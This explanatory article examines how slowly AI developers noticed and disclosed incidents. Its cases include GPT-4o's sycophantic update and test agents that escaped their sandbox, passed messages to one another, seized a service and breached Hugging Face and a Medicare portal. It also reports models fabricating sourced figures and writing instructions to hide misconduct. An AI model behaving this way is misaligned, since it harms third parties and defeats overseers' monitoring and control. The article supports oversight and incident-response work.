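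OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In a comparison with the existing version, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that comparison also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly repeated the signal that OpenAI had just used for training. The safety tests mainly covered harm that malicious users could cause. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update.

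| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong, and late that night changes the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Free users have the previous version again, with paying users due later that day; OpenAI publishes its first account |
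| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

Users had complained widely in the meantime. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. A post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), describes the progress of the rollback on 29 April.

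OpenAI noticed the error three days after the release began and started acting on it within hours. The error was older than three days, though, because the faulty mixture of rewards dates from training. OpenAI could act fast because it still had the previous version, but restoring that version also removed any improvements in the update.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when comparison tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and in some cases run an extra trial with volunteers. According to the first account, OpenAI would also give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should be a more accurate signal than immediate ratings, which can reward advice that only sounds good, but it takes longer to arrive.

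### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, seven days after the breach ended. The report also lists earlier signals. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a service that the agents used broke down, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff shut the service down and added new restrictions. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day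 agents were on the internet again.

The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. By 20 July, OpenAI had held some of the relevant information for 55 days without changing what it did. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though it says this is clearer in hindsight.

Hugging Face's staff and software detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI noticed it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its announcement of 21 July. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about activity in its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The two companies found the connection on 20 July by comparing the stolen login details that each had discovered.

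OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. OpenAI therefore took between a few hours and nine days to act, depending on which step counts as the end of the problem.

### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

After the breach, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and tests for similar cases. By 12 August it had found that on 18 June one of its models had gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare health insurance. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was looking for government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model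 had opened anyone's medical records.

OpenAI told the agency by email on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. The portal was open for 89 days after the access. OpenAI took about 55 of those days to notice and another 29 to tell the agency, which took the last five to close the portal.

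Two smaller incidents show the same split. In one, a model in training made up earnings figures and attributed them to a named source. In the other, an unreleased model added unrelated instructions to its own working summaries. OpenAI disclosed both on 16 September, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the dates when each happened and when OpenAI discovered it.

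| Incident | Happened | Time to notice | Time to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 2–3 days | 2 days |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 7–9 days | 1 day or less |
| Made-up earnings figures | 15 May 2026 | 10 days | 114 days |
| Instructions in summaries | 18 July 2026 | 22 days | 38 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | about 55 days | about 29 days |

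Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a comparable delay. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The disclosure came three to four months after the first of these tests, which includes the time Anthropic took to notice. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

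OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem fastest, probably because millions of people were using the model and could complain. Nobody outside the company was watching its training runs, and the owner of a website may not realise that an AI agent has got in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

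### Noticing sooner

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users and waits before giving it to the rest. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a first stage of 1% would have exposed about five million people to the flattering model, while the other 99% would have waited longer for any real improvement.

A small stage can also miss rare harms. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 conversations contain no example of it. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the group's size was probably not the main problem, because the measures OpenAI relied on made flattery look like success. A longer trial with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident, wrongly, that the update was a success.

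Monitoring can find errors that no user sees. OpenAI later ran the automated reviewer from its products on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards during the tests to measure the models' maximum capabilities, but a monitor that only alerts staff, without blocking anything, need not affect that measurement.

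Monitoring also shows how common a fault is. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Developers can compare such rates to check whether a correction has worked, although two models may differ for many reasons.

The drawback of monitoring is the number of false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors a billion runs, 100 of which contain a serious incident. A monitor that catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000 produces about 10,090 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are real. Staff who see mostly false alarms may dismiss a real one.

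Searching old records is slow and expensive. OpenAI said that its review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Checking the runs as they happened would also have been expensive, but it might have revealed the June breach before the agents reached Hugging Face in July.

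### Deciding in advance when to stop

In June, staff received an alert and correctly traced it to a hacking test, but they still had to decide whether to stop the test, so more monitoring would not have been enough. With a stopping rule, developers make this decision beforehand. For example, the rule might require them to stop all similar tests after any unauthorised internet access until someone has explained how it happened and checked that it can't happen again.

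The board that monitored the heart drugs had such a limit for harm, although the limit was only advisory. OpenAI's release process in 2025 left the decision to judgement, and the company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to testers' doubts. Under the policy OpenAI adopted afterwards, such doubts can block a release.

A strict rule stops a lot of harmless work. If there is one false alarm a week and each stops all testing for two days, the developer loses 29% of its testing time. If the rule stops only the affected test, and there are ten tests of equal size, the developer loses about 3%. But stopping only one test can leave the cause in place. In July, OpenAI shut down the service the agents had taken over and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents used another weakness.

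### Telling others before the facts are complete

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed notifying Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it is better to share even partial information. The delay mattered because only Services Australia could fix the weakness in its portal. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, and somebody else could have found the same way in during that time.

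An early notice is more likely to contain mistakes. Hugging Face announced its breach within three days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the company's later corrections, including how long the attack had lasted and which outside parties had played a part. Its author, Dubach, still thinks the first notice claimed as much as the company could then know. OpenAI also explained its GPT-4o update in two stages. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first account thin, but Willison (2025) compared the second, published three days later, to a good report on a system failure.

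In September 2026 OpenAI set itself the aim of publishing incidents within six business days if they need little further work and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline, although outsiders may most need a warning about these. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted it had often held incidents back to publish several together.

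Warning the people affected is separate from publishing. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane says the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident something has happened, but he does not commit to a deadline. He notes that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. A developer can satisfy both by sending a short warning first and the analysis later. But if it waits until it is confident before sending the warning, a slow investigation still delays that warning.

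### Pausing so that evaluation can catch up

Pausing training stops the updates, so the developer can correct the training before the model learns more from it, but the pause doesn't speed up the investigation.

After stopping the research model in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). It also called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests had revealed that the model acted outside its instructions, according to MTV Uutiset's *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä*.

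Whether a pause has a lasting effect depends on what the developer changes during it. Suppose training produces 100 terabytes of records a day and the developer can review 60. After 30 days, 1,200 terabytes are waiting, and a 20-day pause clears them. If training then resumes at the old rate with the same reviewers, the backlog again grows by 40 terabytes a day. The two-day interruption in early July shows the danger of resuming before the cause is clear.

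The most obvious objection is that pauses and controls delay research. OpenAI said in July that its new controls would do so. Some commentators also fear that strict rules would help China overtake the United States. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* names Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who want rapid development to continue, and the Indian Express reports that Huang and President Donald Trump see no need for new safety laws. The concern about China applies more to a long slowdown across the American industry than to one company's two-week pause. But a company that pauses alone still gives its rivals time to catch up, which is a reason to keep pauses short or coordinate them.

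Another objection is that some errors appear only when people use a model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made this point about changes in tone and style. Because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, it might have learned nothing by waiting a month before release, unless it had used the time to follow up its testers' doubts. Pauses work best when unexamined evidence already exists, as it did in OpenAI's records in July. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, told Wired that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

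### Incidents missing from the record

These cases are a biased sample, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it. The longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and developers notice half of them after one month and the other half after a year. A list of incidents from the past six months will include only those noticed after one month, so the average delay will appear to be one month when it is really six and a half.

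Developers also choose much of what they disclose. According to NDTV, OpenAI admitted some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. In one case it knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki site but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident. OpenAI has also warned that its published reports are incomplete and do not show how often its models misbehave. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents, so a long list may partly reflect a careful search.

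Most of the dates come from the developers. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period excludes the signals from May and June, which matter most for judging how early OpenAI could have noticed the problem.
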